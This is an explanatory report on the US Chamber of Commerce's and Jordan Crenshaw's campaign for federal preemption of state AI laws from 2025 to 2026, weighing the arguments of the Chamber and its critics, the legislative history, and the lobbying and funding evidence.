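# Criticism of Jordan Crenshaw and the US Chamber of Commerce over AI lobbying

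## What the Chamber and Crenshaw want on state AI laws

The US Chamber of Commerce is a business lobbying organisation in Washington. Through 2025 and 2026 it has pressed Congress to stop states from enacting broad laws on artificial intelligence and to set one national policy. Jordan Crenshaw, who heads its technology policy arm, has been one of the campaign's main voices. AI safety groups, consumer and civil rights organisations and state legislators object that the campaign's proposals would remove protections and serve large companies. Much of their criticism targets the Chamber, the tech industry or a particular bill rather than Crenshaw by name.

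The Chamber calls itself the world's largest business federation, and Crenshaw wrote in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that it represents more than three million businesses. It is separate from the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, and from the California and Colorado chambers. Crenshaw is senior vice president of its technology arm, the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), and runs C_TEC's policy team day to day, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Jordan Crenshaw* profile. He is a lawyer who worked on consumer privacy before he joined the Chamber. He also manages a working group of nearly 300 companies and trade associations that drafts model privacy legislation. The Chamber tends to argue about AI and privacy together, and it wants the same remedy for both.

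That remedy is preemption, which means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It can take several forms. A moratorium bars states from enforcing a certain kind of law for a set time without replacing it, though Congress may write its own rules before the time runs out. A federal standard supplies rules, either as a ceiling, which bars states from setting stricter ones, or as a floor, which overrides only weaker state rules.

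The Chamber wants to end what it calls a "patchwork" of different AI laws in different states. Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious accidents within three days, and Congress is considering a limit of ten. A federal ceiling would make the limit ten days in every state, while a federal floor would let that state keep its three-day rule. A moratorium would suspend the three-day rule without replacing it with the ten-day one.

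### The preemption fight, May 2025 to December 2026

In May 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into its version of the federal budget bill. By 28 May the advocacy group Alliance for the Future (2025) was urging the Senate to keep it. But the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). House Republicans tried again with the annual defence bill late that year and failed, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

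President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the money in a federal broadband programme. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so this one relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

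On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left in force laws on how people use or deploy those models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper noted in *US Federal* that the draft would also have kept laws of general applicability, such as those on fraud or discrimination, which apply whether or not anyone used AI. It also differed from the 2025 moratorium by offering something in exchange. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules.

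In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have stopped states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they took at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so state laws more protective than the bill would survive. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

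In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported that there were three serious federal bills on advanced AI by 4 December. They are the revised FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model; and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". None has passed, but a year and a half after the House adopted a ten-year halt, the main proposals in Congress would let states go further than Washington, which is close to the opposite of what the Chamber has asked for.

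### The case for one national standard

The Chamber's argument begins with the position of a company that sells in every state. Such a company could build a different version of its product for each state's law, or it could build one version that satisfies the toughest of them. The second is usually simpler. So, as Crenshaw and Richards (2025) put it in an article of 18 November, nationwide businesses are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws", wherever they have their headquarters. (Michael Richards was C_TEC's executive director of policy.)

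If that is right, a strict law in one state affects many people who could not vote for the legislators who passed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* (2026), C_TEC's list of priorities, therefore calls on Congress to prevent states "from doing Congress's job" with sweeping laws that affect other states. Neil Bradley (2025), the Chamber's chief policy officer, argued that AI does not stop at state borders and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states.

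Crenshaw and Richards also point to the number of bills, citing more than 1,100 AI-related bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group that takes the same side, counted 1,134 introduced and 131 enacted. The Chamber worries partly about the content of these laws, several of which it calls "sweeping", and partly about the differences between them. At a Chamber technology summit that Crenshaw (2026) wrote up in March, Chip Yager, an executive at Zebra Technologies, said that fifty sets of rules would make it "a whole lot harder for us to scale".

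Zebra can presumably afford lawyers, but the Chamber puts more weight on firms that cannot. Reading a new statute, working out whether it applies and documenting a piece of software all cost money, and a small business has less revenue to spread the cost over. Richards (2025) called the result a "tax on mom-and-pop shops", which would pay lawyers and lobbyists with money they could have invested. Crenshaw and Richards gave the example of a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI to expand across state lines. They supported the argument with a survey of small businesses and a projection of lost jobs.

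Crenshaw gave more detail in a public interview at a George Washington University conference on 8 July 2025, a week after the Senate vote. John Nay, chief executive of the legal AI company Norm Ai, interviewed him, and the university's Regulatory Studies Center published a summary, *AI Regulation* (2025). Crenshaw said that small firms were using AI for design, coding and customer outreach that they would otherwise have to hire people to do. Some had used it to rearrange their supply chains when new tariffs arrived. Compliance costs high enough to deter them from using AI would therefore deprive them of a way to compete with bigger firms.

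In that interview, he proposed a national privacy standard with clear limits based on harm, so that states would not feel the need to write their own. He also suggested that states exempt small businesses from their rules, which would require no preemption. Such exemptions would address the worry about small firms but leave the strictest-state problem unsolved, at least for large companies.

The Chamber argues that existing laws already provide much of the protection people need from harmful uses of AI, in response to the objection that Congress has been slow to act. A lender who discriminates breaks the law whether a person or a program made the decision, and fraud carried out through a chatbot is still fraud. Richards pointed out that Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection regulator, had herself stressed that AI is subject to existing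 law. Bradley added that under the 2025 moratorium state attorneys general could still have enforced privacy, discrimination and consumer protection laws, so long as those laws covered all technologies and not just AI. Crenshaw and Richards likewise said that states should keep enforcing such laws, but they oppose broad statutes that apply only to AI.

Crenshaw accepts that general laws leave some gaps. His standard example is the deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording. His model for filling a gap is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law that makes it a crime to distribute intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. The law forbids one specific harm without regulating AI systems in general. Bradley also used it as evidence that Congress can move quickly when the stakes are high, and that a pause on state laws therefore need not leave a permanent absence of rules.

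At George Washington University, Crenshaw said legislators should decide whether a gap is worth filling by looking at the particular use and the harm it does to people when it goes wrong. He compared hiring with ride-sharing. An employer who relies on an algorithm alone may reject people because of biased data or crude keyword matching, and according to the summary of the discussion, he accepted that limits there would make sense. If algorithms were banned from a ride-sharing app, someone would have to match every driver to every passenger by hand. Both uses affect people's work, so a law that labelled the whole area "high risk" would treat them alike.

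The Chamber also cares about who can sue. In *Comments on AI Markup* (2026), an August letter to the Senate Commerce Committee about bills to protect children online, Crenshaw asked that enforcement stay with the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. He argued that private lawsuits produce inconsistent results and draw resources away from compliance.

These points rest on a claim about national competition. In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) statement of 8 May 2025, Crenshaw backed Senator Ted Cruz's call for a light touch and compared AI to the early internet, which he said grew into e-commerce because government chose freedom over heavy regulation. He asked for "a national policy, rather than a patchwork of state regulations". Bradley wrote that regulatory confusion at home would give China an advantage.

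### From a pause to a permanent framework

The Chamber's aim has hardly changed since that statement, but its methods have. In June 2025 its officials defended the moratorium. Bradley rejected the word "ban" and called it a "learning period", arguing that the pause had an end date and would give Congress time to write a national framework.

After the Senate vote, the Chamber shifted its emphasis to the framework itself. When Trump signed his executive order in December, Crenshaw praised it in a statement from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) but said it was "essential that Congress act" to make a national policy permanent. The fullest recent version of the position is *Marty Durbin Written Testimony* (Durbin, 2026), which the Chamber's senior vice president for policy gave to a House subcommittee on 30 June 2026. Durbin asked for national consistency and for lawmakers to use existing laws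 before they propose new ones. He allowed that "more targeted safeguards may be appropriate" for high-impact uses where AI causes a new kind of harm that no current law covers. He mentioned healthcare, housing and employment as areas where decisions are more consequential than routine business analytics.

Durbin endorsed a specific privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, which would set a single national standard and let people opt out of certain decisions made with AI. He also listed principles for an AI framework but did not commit the Chamber's support to a particular text, although the Obernolte–Trahan draft had been public for almost four weeks.

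States have kept legislating, as Crenshaw predicted in July 2025, and C_TEC has spent part of its time trying to narrow the resulting laws and rules. In October 2026 comments to Colorado officials, Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and for a tighter test of when software has influenced a decision. He also thanked the officials for several revisions. His tone was more accommodating than in his articles, but this is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because anyone who comments on draft rules has to take the statute as given.

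*Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), the Chamber's testimony to New York City Council that month, opposed much of a package of city AI bills on the familiar ground of fragmentation. Jeff Tomkowitz, a senior director at C_TEC, suggested that the council first consider whether it needed the bills at all, since New York State had recently enacted the RAISE Act, its own law on large AI developers. It was slightly odd for the Chamber to use a state AI law as a reason against local ones. Tomkowitz did support emergency planning and protection for employees who report safety concerns in good faith, and he accepted obligations for clearly defined high-risk uses.

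Both documents predate the midterms and Trahan's switch to a floor, so they give little indication of whether the Chamber would settle for one. Its reasoning suggests it would not want to. A floor would guarantee some protection in states that have no AI law, but a company operating nationwide would still have to meet the strictest state's rules.

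## What safety groups, consumer advocates and state legislators object to

Most organised opposition to preemption dates from May and June 2025, when Congress was considering the ten-year moratorium. Critics mainly targeted the bill, the Republicans who backed it and "Big Tech". The Chamber supported the moratorium, but the main coalition letter against it mentioned neither the Chamber nor Crenshaw.

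### The objections

AI safety groups worried most about dangers that no law yet covered. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* that no one a few years earlier had imagined deepfake pornography flooding communities, and that states must be able to respond to whatever comes next. The moratorium would have let states pass laws against new dangers but barred them from enforcing those laws for up to ten years. Maria Cantwell (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, predicted in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states would therefore stop passing such laws.

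The same collection quotes an op-ed by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the AI companies that the moratorium would have freed from state rules. He thought AI was moving too fast for a ten-year freeze, and that a freeze without a federal plan would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another group that campaigns on AI safety, did not reject preemption in principle. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, its analyst Haykel (2025) accepted that one set of rules could spare startups high compliance costs and make the law clearer for businesses and consumers, but objected that Congress was about to remove state laws without replacing them. The state measures lost would have included those on the most advanced AI systems, such as New York's RAISE Act, which was then still a bill.

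Consumer and civil rights groups were more concerned about laws that states had already passed. Their coalition letter of 19 May 2025, the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), has well over a hundred signers, including Public Citizen, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and several trade unions. The signers wrote that a company could deliberately design an algorithm that causes foreseeable harm and still be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". They pointed to biased healthcare decisions, deepfakes of women and girls, and chatbots that had sexualised conversations with minors. They also disputed the idea that regulation holds technology back, arguing that people adopted cars and other new machines more readily once the law held manufacturers responsible for harm.

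State legislators objected to losing their power to regulate AI while Congress was not using its own. On 3 June 2025, 260 of them wrote that a freeze on state AI laws "would cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states", as Data Privacy and Security Insider reported in *State Lawmakers Oppose Proposed 10 Year Freeze on AI Laws Regulations* (2025). Encode supported them, saying that states had acted on children's safety, scams against older people and healthcare, where Congress had failed to act.

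Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) counted 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among the letter's signers. Advocacy groups, including Encode and ARI, organised the letter, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, so it is not evidence of a movement separate from theirs. The signers are also a small share of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators. But the even party split is hard to dismiss, and other conservatives agreed with the signers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the conservative Heritage Foundation and 17 Republican governors, who complained that Congress was "burying" the provision without proper debate.

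### The hearing of 21 May 2025

The day before the House passed the moratorium, one of its subcommittees heard from the Chamber and a leading critic at the same hearing. The witnesses included Sean Heather, the Chamber's senior vice president for international regulatory affairs, and Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of large tech companies. The transcript is the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026).

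Heather spoke mostly about Europe. He said the European Union had passed its AI Act without first checking where existing law fell short, and had classified too many uses of AI as high risk. He also objected to how much companies would have to disclose, which he thought could help people misuse powerful systems and discourage investment in them. He worried that Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia were considering rules like Europe's.

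Kak replied that state laws had nothing in common with European law. About half of the state bills concerned deepfakes, she said, and states had acted on these well before Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Colorado's law required firms to make basic disclosures and assess the effects of their systems, which she called "the stuff of common sense". She also argued that small businesses buy AI as well as build it, and without state rules would have less protection from sellers who exaggerate what their products can do.

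Kak cited an automated system in Arkansas that cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people and one in Michigan that falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. These cases show how much damage a bad system can do before anyone stops it, but they are awkward evidence for leaving AI to the states, because both systems ran state benefit programmes. Kak also described Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother has sued the company, which suggests that people can already bring claims over AI without a special statute, but Kak argued that a lawsuit comes too late for this kind of harm.

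Only Republicans questioned Heather, and most of them asked about Europe. Representative Jay Obernolte asked him whether the moratorium was a good idea. Heather replied that the European Union would not let its member countries each write separate AI rules, and that the Chamber would support a moratorium. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the EU limited its members by adopting common binding rules, which Heather had just criticised in his testimony, while the moratorium came with no rules.

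Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado asked whether the Chamber had data on what a patchwork of state laws would cost. Heather cited an estimate of €330,000 for complying with one part of the European law, but said he did not know of good data on the cost of complying with Colorado's law because these state laws were not yet being enforced.

The Democrats put nearly all their questions to Kak, so nobody pressed Heather on the wording of the bill. When Representative Marc Veasey brought up a report that New Orleans police secretly used facial recognition in a way that conflicted with a 2022 city ordinance, Heather said this sounded like "an enforcement issue, not an AI issue", because a rule already existed. But that rule was about an AI technology, and the moratorium applied to cities as well as states, so it might have stopped New Orleans from enforcing the ordinance.

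### Would general law still have applied?

Heather's answer reflects the Chamber's main reply to its critics, which is that general laws already cover AI and that, as Bradley argued, states could have kept enforcing them under the moratorium. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported this at the hearing by quoting the Massachusetts attorney general, who had said the state's existing laws apply to AI as they would in any other context. That is good evidence that general law covered AI in 2025, but whether states could have kept enforcing it for the next ten years depends on the text of the bill.

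The version that the House passed, published on the U.S. Congress website, would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". Under its broad definitions, an AI system could be any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system could be any software that uses statistics or AI to produce a score or recommendation and so "materially influence or replace human decision making".

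There were two ways for a law to escape the ban. One was for breaking it to carry a criminal penalty, an exemption that the House added shortly before the vote, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The other was to meet these conditions:

- The law's "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures, such as permits, so that more people adopt it.
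- It put no substantive requirement on AI, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a "generally applicable law" that treated AI "in the same manner" as other systems with "comparable functions".
- Any fee it charged was reasonable, based on cost and no different for AI.

Obernolte told the hearing that anyone who thought the bill overrode consumer protection law should "read the freaking bill". He said a state could keep enforcing any law that did not specifically target AI. He and Bradley were relying on the bill's wording about generally applicable law.

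The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, argued that those words would exempt nothing from the ban. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a memo on the committee's website, the association asked what a court should compare AI with. A program that reads medical scans usually replaces a doctor, and a doctor is not a "system". Without a comparable system, a court cannot tell whether a law treats AI the same way. The association also argued that courts count civil lawsuits as a form of regulation, so the ban could have blocked an injured person's claim as well as a regulator's.

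Trial lawyers earn their living from such claims, and the memo went too far in places, such as its warning that a self-driving car could ignore speed limits in a school zone. It also addressed an earlier draft, which lacked the exemption for criminal penalties. But the problem with "comparable functions" remained in the version the House passed.

Another problem with that version is that it joins the conditions in the list with "and", so a law apparently had to meet all of them. Under a literal reading, a state could have enforced its fraud law against an AI company only if the law's main purpose was to help AI spread, which is not the purpose of any fraud law. A court might well have rejected this reading, since it leaves the phrase "generally applicable law" with almost no effect and Obernolte plainly meant something else. A court could also have decided that an ordinary fraud law does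 not "regulate" AI at all. Still, a company sued by a state would have had a respectable argument for dismissal, and courts could have taken years to settle the question.

Haykel's estimate was more cautious than the trial lawyers'. He examined 16 state laws and judged that the moratorium would likely have voided six, might have voided eight more, and would probably have left the other two in force. The six all dealt explicitly with AI, and included the Colorado AI Act, which Senator Robert Rodriguez had sponsored, and an Illinois law on AI in job interviews. The eight included New York's limits on addictive social media feeds and a Texas privacy law, neither of which seemed an intended target. He expected rules on state agencies' own use of AI to survive. Cantwell thought the moratorium would apply to many of those rules too, whenever an agency bought its AI from a company.

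Forty state attorneys general, who would have had to enforce the surviving laws, did not share Bradley's confidence. They called the moratorium "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms".

### A rejected tenant

Suppose a large landlord in Colorado screens applicants with a scoring program, and it rejects a Black applicant who has always paid her rent on time. The program is an automated decision system under the bill's definition.

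| What the applicant could rely on | Under the 2025 moratorium |
|---|---|
| Federal law against housing discrimination | Survives, because the ban bound only states and cities |
| Federal credit reporting law, which entitles her to know that a screening report counted against her and to dispute errors in it | Survives |
| State law against housing discrimination | Probably survives, though the landlord could contest it |
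| State consumer protection law, if the software company lied about its product | Probably survives, though the company could contest it |
| The right under state privacy law to opt out of automated profiling | Doubtful: Cantwell thought it would go, while Haykel rated a similar Texas right as only possibly void |
| Colorado AI Act: notice that AI is in use, reasons for a refusal, and a chance to correct data and appeal to a person | Lost |
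| Colorado AI Act: the duty of landlord and developer to take reasonable care against discrimination | Lost |

The Chamber is mostly right about the top half of the table. The applicant could still sue, and federal law would have protected her whatever happened to Colorado's law.

But she would have found it harder to know that she had a case. A rejected applicant may learn the name of the screening company, but not how the program scores Black applicants compared with white ones. Without the duties in the last two rows, she might have to sue to find out. The coalition letter's signers made the same point about regulators, writing that the ban would often make it "virtually impossible" to learn enough about an AI system to enforce even general laws against it. This seems to me the critics' best argument, because it holds even if Bradley and Obernolte were right about what the exception meant.

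It is harder to say how much protection she would have lost in practice. The Colorado AI Act was not due to take effect until February 2026, so nobody had seen how well its notices and appeals worked. Colorado itself later replaced the law before it took effect.

At the end of June 2025, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz tried to fix the exceptions by adding exemptions for laws that protect children, artists and others. They also cut the moratorium to five years. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen objected in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025) that the moratorium would still block any state law that put an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI. He said this undermined "every consumer protection law", which is an exaggeration, since a court would have had to find the burden excessive first. But companies could have used the clause to challenge even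 the laws the senators had promised to spare. The Senate removed the whole provision the next day.

### Does industry want federal rules?

Some critics doubt that industry wants a national standard at all. At the hearing, Representative Lori Trahan agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers. But she said Republican leaders had killed a bipartisan national privacy bill in the previous Congress as soon as "Big Tech started lobbying against it". If companies can stop federal rules as well as state ones, a moratorium removes their main reason to compromise. Representative Kim Schrier wanted Congress to pass national protections before dealing with preemption.

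Obernolte, a Republican, instead blamed the states, which he said had grown attached to their own privacy laws and now opposed any federal law that would override them. He wanted a moratorium on AI laws to prevent the same problem with AI. Gus Bilirakis, the Republican who chaired the hearing, added that Democratic leaders had blocked an earlier privacy bill when they controlled the House.

Trahan's charge was against large tech companies, and it only partly fits the Chamber, which does not oppose every federal rule. The Chamber has praised the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which forbids a single harm, and endorsed the SECURE Data Act, which would override state privacy laws. In June 2026 its witness did not endorse the Great American AI Act, which would have placed safety duties on AI developers. The Chamber seems willing to accept federal rules if they are narrow or override state laws, but it has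 shown much less interest in broad new duties. Critics who regard disclosure as the bare minimum would therefore still disagree with the Chamber even if the rules were federal.

### What the 2026 drafts changed

The Great American AI Act addressed several of the 2025 objections. It left states free to regulate how people use AI, so the Colorado applicant could have kept her rights to notice and appeal, though the Act might have removed the duties on the company that built the software. The draft also contained federal safety rules, so critics could no longer say that Congress was replacing state law with nothing.

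It did less for the safety groups, which care most about laws on how companies develop advanced AI. The draft would have suspended those laws for three years. If a new danger had appeared in the second year, a state could not have tightened its rules on developers in response. The first FRONTIER Act was narrower but raised the same problem.

By 2026 data centres had become a local political issue, which gave critics a new reason to attack the old moratorium. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* (2026) argued that the word "hardware" in the bill's definitions could have covered data centres, in which case states could not have enforced special rules on their power or water use. The National Conference of State Legislatures had raised a similar worry in May 2025. This reading is uncertain, since a building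 full of AI chips is not obviously an "AI system". Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group, also published its argument during an election campaign against Republicans who had voted for the bill.

Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act goes furthest towards meeting the critics' demands. Kak had told Congress in 2025 to treat the states' measures as "the floor, not the ceiling", and the revised bill would set a federal minimum.

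## Whose interests the Chamber represents

Opponents of preemption often say it serves the companies that lobby for it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's first collection of objections, the Consumer Federation of America called the 2025 moratorium "a clear gift to Big Tech", and the Teamsters union said it would give special treatment to "a select few". After Trump's executive order that December, Liana Keesing of Issue One, a political reform group, said powerful technology companies would fight to keep operating "in a vacuum of accountability".

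These critics were attacking the moratorium and the tech industry. Public Citizen has made a similar charge against the Chamber itself, though not against Crenshaw, and has supported it with figures on the Chamber's lobbyists and donors.

### Counting lobbyists

Organisations that lobby the federal government must report who lobbied for them and on what subjects. For Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched the reports filed with the House of Representatives from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. One mention in a year was enough for a lobbyist to count. They found 3,570 such lobbyists in 2025, 26% of the federal total, up from 1,332 in 2022. The Chamber had 91, more than any other organisation, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

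Many lobbyists work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each lobbyist once per client. Of the 6,110 lobbyist-client pairings in 2025, 82% involved companies or corporate trade groups, and the rest involved unions, universities, advocacy groups and similar organizations.

The 82% includes anyone who raised the subject, whatever they wanted, so it is not the share that opposes regulation. It includes News Corp and other media companies, some of which may well want stricter rules on how AI companies use their work. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) mentions an Israeli company, Bria AI, that hired lobbyists and endorsed a Senate bill on people's right to sue AI companies for harm. The Center for Humane Technology, which is critical of large tech companies, also uses a big lobbying firm.

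The 91 people who lobbied on AI for the Chamber also lobby on many other issues, as Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge, and the Chamber lobbies on almost everything that affects business. Public Citizen's earlier count, *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, also ranked the Chamber first in 2023, with 81 lobbyists. The Chamber's total grew by about 12% in two years, while the number of people lobbying on AI in Washington grew by more than 60%. The two counts used slightly different search terms, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the Chamber ranks first mainly because it has many lobbyists, who now list AI among their other issues. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who used to lobby on tech policy has "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

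The filings also do not show how much the Chamber spends on AI. Bloomberg Government calculated that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first nine months of 2025. But firms do not have to divide their income by subject, so the total includes work on other issues, and it leaves out organisations that file their own reports. Lobbying reports do not cover election spending. Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The super PAC wants Congress to override state AI laws.

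Tanglis and O'Grady go further than their data when they write that the surge in lobbying "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". They show that lobbying grew while Congress did little, but Congress fails to act on many subjects. Lobbyists also failed to get the moratorium passed. The Senate rejected it almost unanimously after state legislators and attorneys general from both parties campaigned against it, as Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) noted, and Broadband Breakfast reported that tech companies lost in Connecticut as well. These defeats are only partial evidence against Public Citizen's claim, because stopping a bill is usually easier than passing one, and industry may have helped to block federal rules while being too weak to remove state ones.

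### Who pays for the Chamber

The Chamber must disclose the size of every contribution of $5,000 or more, but it can withhold the donors' names, and it does. In *The Interests of the Few*, also for Public Citizen, Brown analysed the Chamber's tax form for 2021. The Chamber received nearly $198 million in contributions that year, 97% of it from 1,308 contributions of at least $5,000. These averaged about $146,000, which few small businesses could afford. Forty-six donors gave $1 million or more each, and together they gave nearly half of the total.

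Brown wrote that "organizations usually serve the wishes of those that provide them with income." He argued that the Chamber's positions fit its donors' interests, citing its opposition to tougher merger enforcement and to a ban on noncompete clauses, which stop workers from moving to a rival. The noncompete example is weaker because, as he admits, some small businesses use these clauses too.

Brown also divided the remaining $6 million by the three million businesses that the Chamber claims to represent, which comes to about $2 each. This probably misreads the claim. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *About Us* page, its members include local chambers of commerce and industry associations as well as individual companies. If the three million includes those bodies' own members, the Chamber could be counting a bakery that joined its town's chamber but has never paid the national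 organisation or heard about its AI policy. The figure would then reflect the reach of the Chamber's network and be very weak evidence of how many businesses agree with it.

The donor figures also predate most of the lobbying on AI. Because the donors' names are hidden, outsiders cannot tell whether AI companies were among the 46 largest donors in 2021 or are now. The Chamber relied heavily on large donors long before AI was a major issue in Congress, so AI companies cannot have caused that reliance. In the Chamber's 2012 filing, which Public Citizen also analysed, 43 donors of $1 million or more gave about 45% of the money.

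The Chamber raised $197 million in 2023, of which only $4 million was membership dues, according to *Executive Compensation at the US Chamber of Commerce (2023)* (Paddock, 2025), a blog post based on the 2023 filing. The post does not break down the contributions by size.

The Chamber has at least one public tie to a large AI company. It launched a training program with Google that aims to teach 40,000 entrepreneurs to use AI. The program gives both partners a reason to want small firms to adopt AI, but it is not evidence that Google pays for the Chamber's lobbying.

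The Chamber would have members with a stake in state AI laws even if AI developers gave it nothing. The Colorado AI Act would have bound employers, lenders and landlords as well as software companies. Tanglis and O'Grady found that software companies made up less than a third of corporate lobbying on AI, and that hospitals, retailers and financial companies also lobbied. The interests behind the Chamber's position may therefore be broader than "Big Tech".

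### Small businesses on both sides

The best evidence that the Chamber speaks for more than large donors is a letter of 9 June 2025 supporting the moratorium, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) published with about 185 signers. Five were other national trade associations, for industries such as meat, oil and food equipment, and nearly all the rest were state and local business groups. A few of the local chambers are in towns where large technology companies are based, such as Mountain View and Cupertino in California, but others are in Opelika in Alabama, Keokuk in Iowa and Sweet Home in Oregon.

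Those chambers chose to sign the letter, so their support deserves some weight, but it is less clear how many of their members knew about the letter. The signers described themselves as "representing businesses of all sizes and sectors" but mentioned no vote or consultation, and a local chamber's staff can easily add the chamber's name to a letter from the national organisation.

Seven national associations sent their own letter on 27 June, which U.S. Black Chambers (2025) published. The signers included the National Small Business Association, the U.S. Hispanic Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Women's Business Owners. They wrote that small firms had already struggled with different state privacy laws and that AI laws would repeat the problem. Another signer, the Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council, supported Trump's executive order in December, according to Crowdfund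 Insider (2025).

These groups have a stronger claim than the Chamber to speak for small business, and their letter makes it hard to dismiss the small-business argument as a pretext. But the letter adds less evidence than it seems to about how state laws affect small firms, because the signers took their figures on business owners' attitudes from the Chamber's own survey.

Organised opposition from small businesses is harder to find. On 25 June the National Consumer Law Center and more than a hundred other groups sent the Senate a second letter against the moratorium. The signatories included the American Sustainable Business Council, a business network, and the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for independent businesses against large corporations. Neither is closely comparable to the seven associations, and the letter did not discuss what state laws would cost a small firm.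 Amba Kak's argument that small businesses need protection as buyers of AI has had more support from consumer advocates than from business groups.

Crenshaw has mostly responded to the charge that the Chamber serves large companies by stressing the harm to small ones. In March 2026, Crenshaw wrote that one question had "eclipsed the rest" at the Chamber's technology summit: how to give small businesses certainty when state laws contradict each other. In their 2025 article, Crenshaw and Richards wrote that the solution "isn't to abandon oversight" but to set consistent federal standards. This answers the criticism that the Chamber wants no rules, but doesn't address the suspicion that large companies would benefit most from the rules it wants.

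The American Innovators Network, a group for startups, responded to the charge more directly. Its *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* calls it a myth that a pause helps "Big Tech at the expense of Little Tech", arguing that large companies have hundreds or thousands of lawyers to deal with state laws and startups do not. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* makes the same argument.

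The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why major AI companies also favour a single federal standard, as Bloomberg Government reported. If differing state laws hurt small firms most, they should protect the largest companies from competition, and those companies might be expected to tolerate them. The companies may simply dislike the cost, but some state laws also apply only to major AI developers. New York's RAISE Act, which the moratorium would probably have blocked, does not apply to coffee shop owners, for example.

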